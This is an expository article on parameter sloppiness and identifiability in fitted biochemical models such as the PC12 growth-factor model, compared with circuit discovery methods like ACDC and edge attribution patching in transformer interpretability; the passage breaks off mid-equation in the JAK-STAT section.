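# Parameter sloppiness and identifiability as limits on mechanistic explanations of networks

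## Background: fitted parameters and circuit explanations

A mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, or parameters, is sloppy if its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of those parameters and only weakly on the rest. Such a model can fit its data closely even though the data barely constrain most individual parameters. Researchers first described sloppiness in models of biochemical reactions, and later found it in models of insect flight, particle accelerators and the forces between atoms. Identifiability, a related but older idea, concerns whether data can determine a parameter's value at all.

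Both ideas limit what researchers can infer about a mechanism from a good fit, and a similar worry arises for artificial neural networks. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, researchers often explain a behaviour by pointing to a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they think produces it. They then check that the circuit can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Biologists with a fitted model and interpretability researchers with a circuit both have a mechanism that passes a test, and would like to know whether a different mechanism would also have passed.

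### Fitting a model of a cell

A mechanistic model of a cell lists the molecules involved in some process, states which of them react, and gives the speed of each reaction as a function of concentrations. The result is a set of differential equations, which Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, write as

$$\dot{x} = f(x, p, u), \qquad y = g(x, p, t).$$

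Here $x$ holds the concentrations, $p$ the unknown parameters (mostly reaction rates) and $u$ any outside stimulus, such as a dose of hormone. The second equation is needed because biologists can rarely measure all of $x$, so there are usually fewer observed quantities $y$ than concentrations in the model. An antibody may bind both the active and inactive forms of a protein, for example, and many instruments measure only relative amounts.

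Reaction rates are hard to measure inside a living cell, and values from a test tube may not carry over. Modellers therefore tend to estimate all the parameters at once, by looking for the values that minimise a least-squares cost. Writing $\theta$ for the parameters,

$$C(\theta) = \sum_i \left( \frac{d_i - y_i(\theta)}{\sigma_i} \right)^2,$$

where $d_i$ is a measurement, $y_i(\theta)$ the model's prediction of it and $\sigma_i$ the typical size of the measurement error. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the values with the lowest cost are also the ones that make the data most probable.

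A low fitting error shows that the model is consistent with the data, but not that the modelled mechanism operates in the cell. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) points out that different mechanisms can produce the same output. Even if the equations are right, the fitted parameter values may be wrong, which raises the question of how far they could be moved before the fit got noticeably worse.

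Close to the best fit, the Fisher information matrix gives the answer. For a least-squares problem its entries are

$$F_{jk} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_j} \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

Each entry of $F$ is the product of a prediction's sensitivities to two parameters, summed over all the data. A large diagonal entry means that the parameter strongly affects the predictions. When an off-diagonal entry is nearly as large as the diagonal entries for its two parameters, those parameters move the predictions in nearly the same way, so a change in one can undo a change in the other. If the parameters already fit the data perfectly, a small shift $\delta$ raises the sum of squared errors by $\delta^\top F \delta$.

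The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in parameter space, each a combination of rates. Moving a distance $a$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the cost by $\lambda a^2$, so the surfaces of equal cost are ellipsoids whose width along each axis is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. That width is also the statistical uncertainty in the corresponding combination of rates. Directions with large eigenvalues, which the data constrain tightly, are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy.

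A model is sloppy when its eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude with no clear gap between important and unimportant ones. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) found this pattern in all 17 biological models it examined. There is no agreed cutoff, but *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) suggests calling a model sloppy when the smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of the largest. The eigenvalues also depend on the parameters' units. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) notes that switching a single rate from hertz to kilohertz rescales its row and column of the matrix by a factor of 1,000 without changing any prediction. Most analyses therefore use the logarithms of the parameters, so that the eigenvalues measure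 sensitivity to relative changes.

Identifiability comes in two kinds. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited data of the given type would determine its value, that is, if $y(\theta) = y(\theta')$ implies $\theta_j = \theta'_j$. If a model predicts $AB\,e^{-\theta t}$, the data can determine only the product of $A$ and $B$, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. More measurements of the same quantity would not separate $A$ from $B$, but measuring $A$ by itself would.

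Wieland and colleagues call a parameter practically identifiable if the available, noisy data give it a finite confidence interval. To find the interval, they fix the parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and note where the fitting error exceeds a threshold. They prefer this procedure to estimating uncertainties from the Fisher matrix, which describes the fitting error only near the best fit and can give a finite interval when the true one is infinite.

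Sloppiness and non-identifiability are therefore different. A sloppy direction has a small but positive eigenvalue, so enough data of the same kind will in principle determine the parameter values along it, though the amount needed may be very large.

### A worked example: two decaying exponentials

Take a mixture of two radioactive substances and a counter that registers only their total signal. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, use this model as their first illustration:

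$$y(t) = e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}.$$

Both substances start with a signal of 1, and the unknowns are the two decay rates. Suppose someone observes the total at all times from zero onwards, with unit noise. The sum in the Fisher matrix becomes an integral over time. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $\theta_j$ is $-t\,e^{-\theta_j t}$, so

$$F_{jk} = \int_0^\infty t^2 e^{-(\theta_j + \theta_k)t}\,dt = \frac{2}{(\theta_j + \theta_k)^3}.$$

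At rates of 1 and 1.2 this gives

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.250 & 0.188 \\ 0.188 & 0.145 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entry lies between the two diagonal ones, a sign that the parameters can compensate for each other. The eigenvalues are about 0.392 and 0.0023. The stiff eigenvector, (0.80, 0.60), corresponds roughly to the sum of the two rates, and the sloppy one, (0.60, −0.80), roughly to their difference. The uncertainties, $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, are about 1.6 along the stiff direction and 21 along the sloppy one, a ratio of about 13. We can therefore estimate from the total signal how fast the mixture decays as a whole, but learn very little about how the decay divides between the two substances.

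The curves also show this. If both rates are set to 1.093, the new curve differs from the old one, which starts at a height of 2, by at most 0.003. Raising both rates by 0.1 instead, a step of the same length in parameter space, produces a maximum difference of 0.064, about 25 times as much. This ratio is larger than 13 partly because the valley of good fits bends, which a matrix computed at one point cannot capture.

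The model is almost structurally identifiable. Perfect data would determine the pair of rates but not which rate belongs to which substance, since swapping them leaves the total unchanged. Practical identifiability depends on the noise. At unit noise, with data lying exactly on the curve, sending both rates to infinity flattens the prediction to zero but raises the cost by only 1.83. This is below 3.84, the usual threshold for a 95% interval, so neither rate has an upper bound. With noise a hundred times smaller, all costs grow by a factor of 10,000 and both intervals become finite. Even then, setting both rates to 1.093 gives a cost of only about 0.12, so the data cannot rule out that the two substances have the same rate.

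This does not harm predictions of the total signal at new times. As Transtrum and colleagues explain, a model with loose parameters still predicts well as long as the prediction depends on the same stiff combinations as the data did. But if the second substance is removed, the two settings that had agreed to within 0.003 give $e^{-t}$ and $e^{-1.093t}$, which differ by up to 0.033, because the experiment measures the first substance alone and the original data measured the sum. Gelens and colleagues make the general point that sloppiness can help prediction and, for the same reason, weaken the link between a good fit and the underlying mechanism.

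Two parameters are too few to show the full sloppy pattern. The ratio of the smaller eigenvalue to the larger here is about 0.006, still above the one-in-a-thousand threshold, but it quickly falls below that with more substances. Waterfall, Casey and colleagues, in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, analyzed twelve common radioactive isotopes, using logarithms of the rates. Each eigenvalue differs from the next by nearly a factor of ten, and the smallest is about $10^{10}$ times smaller than the largest. Their model is exactly right and their data are complete, so the sloppiness comes from adding up many curves of similar shape. Well-separated rates reduce it. With two substances at rates of 1 and 10, and uncertainties expressed as relative changes, the ratio of the larger uncertainty to the smaller falls from about 13 to about 3.

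### A network as a graph

Anyone with a trained neural network's file can read every weight exactly, so nobody has to estimate the parameters. But we still lack an account of what the weights do together.

Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither kind of component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector after layer $L$ is

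$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right),$$

where $h_0$ is the original embedding of the text and the other terms are the outputs of all the components so far.

Because the stream is a sum, one can split the input to any component into contributions from each earlier component. The network then becomes a graph in which the heads and MLPs are nodes and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output. Researchers can also draw a finer graph, with individual neurons or token positions as nodes, and they have to choose the level of detail before searching for a circuit.

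They also have to specify the behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out and a number that measures it. They then choose the graph and remove as much of it as possible while preserving the behaviour. In subject–verb agreement, for example, a good model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", and the measure could be the probability of "are" minus that of "is". Each clean prompt like this one has a corrupted partner that calls for the opposite answer, here "The key on the cabinet".

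Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its activation, the vector it outputs. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with an average over many prompts. Patching replaces it with the activation from another input, so the model runs on the clean prompt while the chosen component outputs what it would have output on the corrupted one. If the preference for "are" drops, the component carried information that the behaviour depends on. Researchers can also alter a single edge, so that only one receiving component gets the changed signal. The choice of replacement matters because a component may never output zero in normal use, and setting it to zero can then break the network for reasons unrelated to the task.

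### Searching for the circuit

Testing every edge by hand is slow, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, patches each with its corrupted value, and measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact network. It measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If removing an edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm permanently removes it before testing the next. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

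The circuit that ACDC finds depends on how the algorithm is run as well as on the network. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and in one case the order in which the algorithm visited the edges changed the outcome. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it patched in corrupted activations and recovered the correct circuit perfectly when it used zeros. These two results could be checked against a circuit known in advance, which is almost never possible.

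ACDC also needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tries. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted one, and make a single backward pass to obtain gradients. The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

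$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

the change in $u$'s output between the two prompts, multiplied by the rate at which the loss $L$ responds to $v$'s input. They then keep the $k$ edges with the largest scores in absolute value.

EAP is a linear approximation to patching. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that its scores correlated only weakly with true patching effects, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. EAP still matched circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, though Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are themselves imperfect.

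One source of error in EAP is a flat gradient. If a small change to an activation at the clean prompt barely affects the loss, EAP scores the edge near zero, even when replacing the whole activation would change the answer. The Fisher matrix has a similar limitation, because a derivative at one point is a poor guide to what happens further away. Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several points on the straight line between the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts, and five points were enough. Scores from their variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), correlated with true patching effects at above 0.8 on every task they tried, and plain EAP always correlated less well. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes the method in these terms.

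Other circuit-finding methods use gradient descent to learn which edges to drop. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), these methods usually find smaller circuits, but the training adds its own randomness and sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate.

### Faithfulness and overlap

Once a method has proposed a circuit, researchers check its faithfulness: how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the full network. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value while the circuit works on the clean prompt. If $b$ is the full network's performance on clean prompts, $b'$ its performance on corrupted ones and $m$ the performance of the circuit, then

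$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network, and 0 means that it does no better than a network given the wrong prompt. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges and a score of at least 0.85. Some researchers call a circuit faithful only if removing it also destroys the behaviour. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

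Faithfulness compares a circuit with the network. Researchers compare two circuits with each other by their overlap, also known as the Jaccard index or intersection over union, which is the number of elements the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share half their edges therefore have an overlap of only one third (50/150). Overlap also depends on whether one counts nodes or edges. In experiments by Hanna and colleagues, circuits for unrelated tasks often shared a quarter of their nodes but only 5 to 15% of their edges.

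A circuit can share most of its parts with a faithful one and still be unfaithful because it lacks an essential part. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges because they lacked the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which every other method scored highly. In another comparison, a circuit for naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" calls for "gems") and a circuit for matching capitals to countries had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not have revealed this difference.

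A modeller of cells often takes the wiring as given and infers the rates, whereas an interpretability researcher has all the numbers and must decide which part of the wiring to call the explanation. Both judge a candidate by its output under conditions they have chosen. Many settings of the rates can fit one set of measurements, which raises the question of whether many circuits can pass one test. Hanna and colleagues allowed that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness. They expected a circuit that was also complete to be "relatively unique", but found completeness hard to test. A complete circuit includes every important component, even those that work against the behaviour.

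## A growth-factor signalling model with 48 parameters

*The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (Brown, Hill and colleagues, 2004) presents a model of signalling in rat tumour cells that is the standard example of many rate settings fitting the same measurements. The data left each of the model's 48 unknown rates uncertain by a factor of 50 or more. The model still produced a prediction that surprised the researchers, and their experiment agreed with it. Other groups have since reused the model to argue about whether such rates can be known at all.

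### The cells, the equations and the fit

PC12 cells come from a tumour of the rat adrenal gland. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes them divide, while prolonged treatment with nerve growth factor (NGF) makes them stop dividing and turn into neuron-like cells. Both growth factors activate a protein called Ras. Ras activates Raf1, which activates Mek, which activates Erk. Erk is active only briefly after EGF treatment but stays active after NGF treatment, and biologists associate this sustained activity with the change into neuron-like cells.

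Brown and colleagues suspected that two side branches explained the difference. One runs through the proteins PI3K and Akt and suppresses Raf1, which should reduce Erk activity. The other runs through Rap1 and B-Raf and further activates Mek. The model also contains a feedback loop in which active Erk leads to the shutdown of Sos, the protein that activates Ras.

The model consists of 28 differential equations. Most of its reactions follow the Michaelis–Menten formula, a common approximation for the speed of a reaction that an enzyme $E$ carries out on a substrate $S$:

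$$v = \frac{k_{\mathrm{cat}}\,[E]\,[S]}{K_M + [S]}.$$

$k_{\mathrm{cat}}$ is the maximum reaction rate per enzyme molecule, and $K_M$ is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme runs at half that rate. Twenty-two reactions of this type account for 44 of the parameters. The other four are the rates at which the two growth factors bind to and unbind from their receptors.

Brown and colleagues fitted the model to 68 data points in 14 time series from four laboratories. The data sets came in different units, so they also had to fit 11 scale factors, making 59 adjustable numbers in all. With so many, they did not trust a single best fit. They used a Monte Carlo method, a random walk through parameter space that visits each setting in proportion to how well it fits the data, and kept 704 independent settings out of more than 15,000. To make a prediction, they ran the model with all 704 and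 reported the average and the spread, where a wide spread meant that the data did not support a prediction.

Most of the 48 rates matter to the fit, even though the data constrain them only loosely. Brown and colleagues tested this by changing one rate at a time and holding the rest fixed. For 37 of the 48, a twofold change made the fit significantly worse, though the number fell to 9 when they counted only the fit to Erk activity. The rates are loosely constrained because, when all of them are free to move, the others can make up for a change in any one.

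About 80% of the eigenvectors, which are combinations of rates, could vary by more than a factor of ten, but the data tightly constrained a few of them. The stiffest was roughly the ratio of the rates that switch Ras and Raf off to the rates that switch them on. Mutations in these two proteins often cause cancer, so the fit identified a plausible control point even though it could not determine any of the individual rates there.

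### Seventeen models

Gutenkunst and colleagues wanted to know whether this model was peculiar. Their other 16 models came mostly from BioModels, a public database, and covered daily rhythms, cell division, metabolism and signalling, with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. Few of these had ever been systematically fitted to data. The survey therefore treated the published parameter values $\theta^*$ as the truth and measured how far a model's behaviour moved away when the parameters changed:

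$$\chi^2(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\left\langle \left(\frac{\Delta y_s}{\sigma_s}\right)^2 \right\rangle.$$

Here $\Delta y_s$ is the change in the level of molecule $s$ when the parameters move from $\theta^*$ to $\theta$, and $\sigma_s$ is the highest level the molecule reaches. The angle brackets stand for an average over time, over every kind of molecule in the model and over the experimental conditions the original modellers considered. The second derivatives of $\chi^2$ with respect to the logarithms of the parameters, taken at $\theta^*$, form the Fisher information matrix of an ideal experiment that records every molecule at every moment.

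In all but one of the models, the eigenvalues spanned a factor of more than a million, so the longest axis of the ellipsoid of good fits was over a thousand times as long as the shortest. The eigenvalues were also spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Missing measurements cannot explain this spread, because the ideal experiment has none. Differences in the natural speeds of the reactions cannot explain all of it either, because the eigenvalues still covered five orders of magnitude when Gutenkunst and colleagues reset every rate and concentration in the PC12 model to one.

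To see whether the eigenvectors aligned with single parameters, they compared two uncertainties for each parameter. One assumes all the other parameters are known and is proportional to $1/\sqrt{H_{ii}}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The other lets those parameters vary and is proportional to $\sqrt{(H^{-1})_{ii}}$. If an eigenvector points along the parameter, the two are equal. In the example of two radioactive substances with decay rates of 1 and 1.2, the uncertainty in the slower rate is 2.0 if we know the faster one and 12.8 if we do not, a ratio of 0.16. Very few parameters in the 17 models had a ratio near 1. The eigenvectors mix many rates, so the eigenvalues do not rank the reactions by importance.

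These uncertainties persist with ordinary amounts of extra data. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely parameters could be estimated from 100 data points per parameter, each accurate to 10%, if the model were exactly right. In most of the 17 models, many parameters still had a 95% interval whose upper end was more than twice its lower end.

The result depends on the choice of experiments. The survey used the conditions that each model's developers had chosen to study, and Gutenkunst and colleagues noted that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would not produce a sloppy spectrum. Much of the later debate was about how hard such experiments would be to find.

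### How a loose model can predict

Brown and colleagues used their 704 settings to predict what would happen if a drug blocked PI3K. They expected a large effect because they thought the PI3K branch cut short the Erk response to EGF. Blocking it should then make the response last, and EGF should turn the cells into neurons as NGF does. The model instead predicted that the response would stay brief. When they treated PC12 cells with the PI3K inhibitor LY294002, Erk activity after EGF did stay brief, and the cells did not take on the shape of neurons. The agreement was qualitative, but the result contradicted what the modellers had believed when they drew the wiring diagram.

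A model can therefore predict well even when its parameters are loosely constrained. The successful prediction did not confirm the parameter values, because settings whose individual rates differed by orders of magnitude had all predicted nearly the same curve. It did not confirm all of the wiring either. Brown and colleagues found that they could delete the loop from PI3K to Akt and get similar predictions, although the fitting error rose by about 30%. Gutenkunst and colleagues add that a single pathway in a model, with its rates suitably adjusted, may represent two parallel pathways in the cell.

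We can see why this works from the formula for the uncertainty of a prediction. Let $g$ be the list of sensitivities of the predicted quantity $z$ to the logarithms of the parameters, and let $v_k$ and $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for the data. Close to the best fit,

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) \approx \sum_k \frac{(g\cdot v_k)^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A sloppy direction has a very small $\lambda_k$, so its term in the variance is very large unless the prediction, like the data, barely depends on that direction. If the squared sensitivities $(g\cdot v_k)^2$ shrink in proportion to the eigenvalues, every direction adds the same amount to the variance.

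Now suppose someone measures each rate separately, with the same relative error $s$. The errors are then independent, and the variance of the prediction becomes $s^2\sum_k (g\cdot v_k)^2$. No eigenvalue offsets a large sensitivity here, so a prediction that is very sensitive to any direction is uncertain unless $s$ is small. A collective fit avoids this problem because its errors are correlated, so when one rate is too high, another fitted rate compensates for it.

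Gutenkunst and colleagues worked out how much this matters for the PI3K prediction, which depends on 24 of the 48 parameters. To get a comparably tight prediction from direct measurements, experimenters would have to know all 24 to within 25%, and measuring even one rate that precisely inside a living cell would be hard. They then kept 23 of the parameters that precise but left the rate at which Raf1 activates Mek unmeasured, assuming that an informed guess could place it within a 1,000-fold range. The prediction became too uncertain to be useful, even though every parameter was better known than after the original fit. The same thing happened for about 18 of the 24 parameters.

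They advised modellers to fit models collectively, judge them by their predictions, with proper error bars, and stop worrying about the parameters. This is good advice for predicting Erk's behaviour, but it is less useful to someone who wants the rates themselves or plans to use the model far from the conditions of the original data.

### Five experiments for 48 parameters

The looseness of the parameters could come from the network or from the experiments. In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) used the same PC12 model to argue that it comes from the experiments.

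Fisher information from independent experiments adds up, so if experiment $c$ has Fisher matrix $F_c$, the matrix for the whole set is $\sum_c F_c$. A direction stays sloppy in the total only if it is sloppy in every experiment. Two experiments that each leave a long valley of good fits can therefore jointly determine all the parameters if the valleys run in different directions.

The Michaelis–Menten formula shows how this can happen. When there is little substrate, the reaction speed is about $(k_{\mathrm{cat}}/K_M)[E][S]$, so the data determine only the ratio of the two parameters. When substrate is abundant, the reaction reaches its maximum speed, $k_{\mathrm{cat}}[E]$, and the data determine only $k_{\mathrm{cat}}$. One experiment of each kind separates the two parameters. In normal PC12 cells, many of the enzymes have little substrate, and Apgar and colleagues found that some of their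 best experiments worked by forcing the cell to make far more of a substrate than usual.

"Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design" considers 164,500 simulated experiments. Each combined a dose of EGF, NGF or both with hundredfold increases or decreases in the levels of up to three proteins. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10%. Further experiments were then added one at a time, each chosen because it brought the most additional directions within 10%. Five experiments were enough to determine all 48 parameters to that precision.

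The choice of experiments mattered more than their individual quality. Apgar and colleagues also tried adding the experiments that did best on their own, and adding experiments at random. Neither approach had determined every parameter after 20 experiments, and beyond the first few, the best individual experiments did about as well as the random ones. The permitted changes to the cell mattered too:

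| Changes allowed in each experiment | Parameters determined to within 10% | Experiments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-factor doses only | 25 | 2 |
| Doses and one protein | 45 | 17 |
| Doses and up to two proteins | 47 | 8 |
| Doses and up to three proteins | 48 | 5 |

When only the doses were varied, no number of further experiments helped. The five successful experiments would be difficult in a real laboratory, because most of the cultures would each need several genetic changes at once. An alternative version of the model, with more typical $K_M$ values, required 15 experiments, each with only one altered protein.

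Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) replied in a short *Comment* that part of the improvement came from a much larger number of effective data points. Transtrum (2017) gives figures for this in the lecture slides *Optimal Experimental Design*. The original 68 points covered only a few of the proteins, and Transtrum assumes an error of 20% on each. The five new experiments record every molecule at 100 time points with an error of 10%, which gives about 200 times as many measurements. Statistical uncertainty is proportional to the noise and falls with the square root of the amount of data, so 200 times the data at half the noise would narrow the uncertainties, on a logarithmic scale, by a factor of about 28 even if the new experiments were of the same kind as the original ones.

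That explains much of the gain, but cannot explain all of it. Five well-chosen experiments succeeded where twenty randomly chosen ones failed, and the ideal data that Gutenkunst and colleagues assumed were also plentiful and accurate to 10%. Transtrum accepts in the slides that the main conclusions of Apgar and colleagues survive the objection, and points out that the eigenvalues for the five experiments still cover five orders of magnitude. The model had become identifiable while remaining sloppy, a combination that *Sloppy models can be identifiable* examines in other biochemical networks.

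In their *Reply to Comment*, Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) maintained that the uncertainty depends on the set of experiments, and that the parameters "are in principle knowable". Their original study did not show whether anyone could find the right experiments in practice, because they had chosen the experiments using the true parameter values, which the experiments were meant to estimate.

Hagen, White and Tidor removed this advantage in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design* (2013). They treated the published model as the real cell and hid its parameters. After one ordinary simulated experiment with noisy data, they fitted the model, used the fitted values to choose the next experiment from 150,475 candidates, simulated it, and fitted again. Many of the early fitted values were badly wrong but still led to good choices of experiment. Six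 further experiments brought the uncertainty in each of the 48 parameters below 10%. On average, only two parameters ended up more than 10% from their true values, and none was off by more than 30%. The fitted models also predicted the results of experiments not used in the fitting. Each experiment again supplied 3,200 measurements, from 32 molecules at 100 times, so the point about the quantity of data still applies.

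The two camps by now mostly agreed on the mathematics. In *Optimal experiment selection for parameter estimation in biological differential equation models*, Transtrum and Qiu (2012) called the five-experiment result a dramatic improvement, but said the approach might still need a great deal of data. They found that a similar method could also recover the parameters of three invented gene networks, which had 29, 35 and 49 unknown parameters. But they could often constrain a chosen prediction with far fewer experiments than they needed to recover the parameters. Whether recovering the parameters is worth the extra experiments depends on what the model is for.

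### Experiments that expose missing mechanisms

All of these simulations used data from a model with exactly the right equations. Apgar and colleagues acknowledged that their optimism about predictions depended on the wiring being close enough to the truth. In *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) asked how the five experiments would affect a slightly wrong model.

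They did not perform the experiments on cells, but built a more detailed model to play the part of the cell. The Michaelis–Menten formula summarises a process with two steps, in which enzyme and substrate first bind to each other and the pair then releases the product:

$$E + S \rightleftharpoons ES \rightarrow E + P.$$

White and colleagues wrote out both steps for every such reaction, which raised the number of parameters from 48 to 70. They successfully fitted this larger model to simulated data from the original experiments. They also chose its rates so that the Michaelis–Menten formula would be wrong by no more than 10% for each reaction on its own. A modeller checking the reactions one at a time would have had no reason to distrust the smaller model.

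White and colleagues then simulated the five experiments with the 70-parameter model and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. With 7,000 data points, an adequate model would have had a sum of squared errors of about 7,000. The actual sum was usually above 100,000 and never below 96,000. No setting of the 48 parameters matched even the data used for the fit, so the problem was not overfitting, in which a model matches the data it was fitted to but fails on new data. They repeated the test with many other parameter settings of the larger model that agreed with the original experiments, and the fits were consistently about as bad.

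To express the size of the failure, they added a second source of error to the usual measurement noise and let $f$ be its size relative to that noise. With $M$ data points, $N$ parameters and a minimum sum of squared errors $C_{\min}$, the estimate is

$$f = \sqrt{\frac{C_{\min}}{M-N} - 1}.$$

A model with no detectable flaw has an $f$ near zero, and an $f$ above 1 means that the model's errors exceed the noise. For the five experiments $f$ was 3.7, which widens all the error bars by a factor of $\sqrt{1+f^2}$, or about 3.8. The parameters then have uncertainties of up to 40% instead of 10%, still far better than in the original fit, where some were unknown to within a factor of a million. But an error of 40% in either direction on a protein's predicted activity covers almost the whole range that the activity could take. White and colleagues concluded that the model had lost all its predictive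 power, although it had predicted well when its parameters were poorly constrained.

This calculation treats the model's errors as independent random noise. White and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor description of the PC12 case, where whole time series were off in the same direction. A better description of the errors might make some of the predictions usable, but the model would still fit the data poorly.

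Their other test used real measurements of how well cells in the lining of the mouse intestine survive radiation, which depends on how fast they repair their DNA. In 19 early experiments the mice had received two unequal doses a few hours apart, and cell survival depended on whether the larger dose came first. A model with six parameters reproduced this asymmetry, with $f$ at 0.76 and an uncertainty of 0.41, but its parameters remained poorly determined. White and colleagues searched 21,870 possible experiments for ones that would determine them, carried out nine and repeated seven to check the results. With all 35 experiments in the fit, $f$ rose to 2.0, with an uncertainty of 0.33, and the model no longer predicted the asymmetry. It probably failed because DNA repair proceeds at more speeds than the model allows, though nobody knew exactly which mechanism to add.

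White and colleagues attribute both failures to the even spacing of the eigenvalues. A more realistic model has extra parameters, and in a sloppy system no gap separates their eigenvalues from the simpler model's. Experiments that stiffen the simpler model's sloppy directions are therefore likely to stiffen some directions found only in the more realistic model. Leaving out a parameter combination with eigenvalue $\lambda$ adds roughly $\lambda$ to the sum of squared errors. At an eigenvalue of 0.01, the omission has no noticeable effect, but if new experiments raise the eigenvalue to 1,000, the fit becomes much worse. In the PC12 test, about 60 of the larger model's 70 eigenvalues rose above the noise, too many for 48 parameters to match. The larger model also still had undetermined parameters, so switching to it would mean starting the experimental design again.

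White and colleagues suggest that a sloppy model may be useful because of the details it omits. In their view, it predicts well under conditions where those details do not matter, and many of its parameters do not matter under those conditions either. They advise modellers to look for informative experiments only where the model is accurate, but concede that this is often hard to know in advance.

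## Testing identifiability in the JAK-STAT pathway

The argument over the PC12 model was mostly about simulated experiments. A modeller with one fitted model and one set of real measurements first needs to know which parameters those measurements determine. *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) presents a procedure for determining this. It demonstrates the procedure on a model with seven parameters, few enough to trace each uncertainty back to a gap in the measurements.

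### The model and its measurements

The model describes how cells respond to erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. The hormone activates a receptor on the cell surface, and JAK2, an enzyme attached to the receptor, then helps add a phosphate group to the protein STAT5. Phosphorylated STAT5 molecules form pairs, which enter the nucleus and switch on genes. After a delay, the pairs lose their phosphate, separate and return to the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

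Four concentrations represent this cycle: unphosphorylated STAT5 ($x_1$), single phosphorylated molecules ($x_2$), pairs in the cytoplasm ($x_3$) and pairs in the nucleus ($x_4$). Phosphorylation, pairing, entry into the nucleus and return to the cytoplasm run at the speeds

$$v_{\text{phos}} = p_1 u x_1, \quad v_{\text{pair}} = p_2 x_2^2, \quad v_{\text{in}} = p_3 x_3, \quad v_{\text{out}} = p_4 x_4^{\tau},$$

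where $u$ is the measured activity of the receptor and $x_4^{\tau}$ is $x_4$ after the delay. The pairing term contains a square because two molecules have to meet. Each concentration then changes by what these steps add and remove, with factors of two because a pair contains two molecules:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{x}_1 &= 2 v_{\text{out}} - v_{\text{phos}}, & \dot{x}_2 &= v_{\text{phos}} - v_{\text{pair}}, \\
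\dot{x}_3 &= \tfrac{1}{2} v_{\text{pair}} - v_{\text{in}}, & \dot{x}_4 &= v_{\text{in}} - v_{\text{out}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The data consist of two time series,

$$y_1 = s_1 (x_2 + 2x_3), \qquad y_2 = s_2 (x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3),$$

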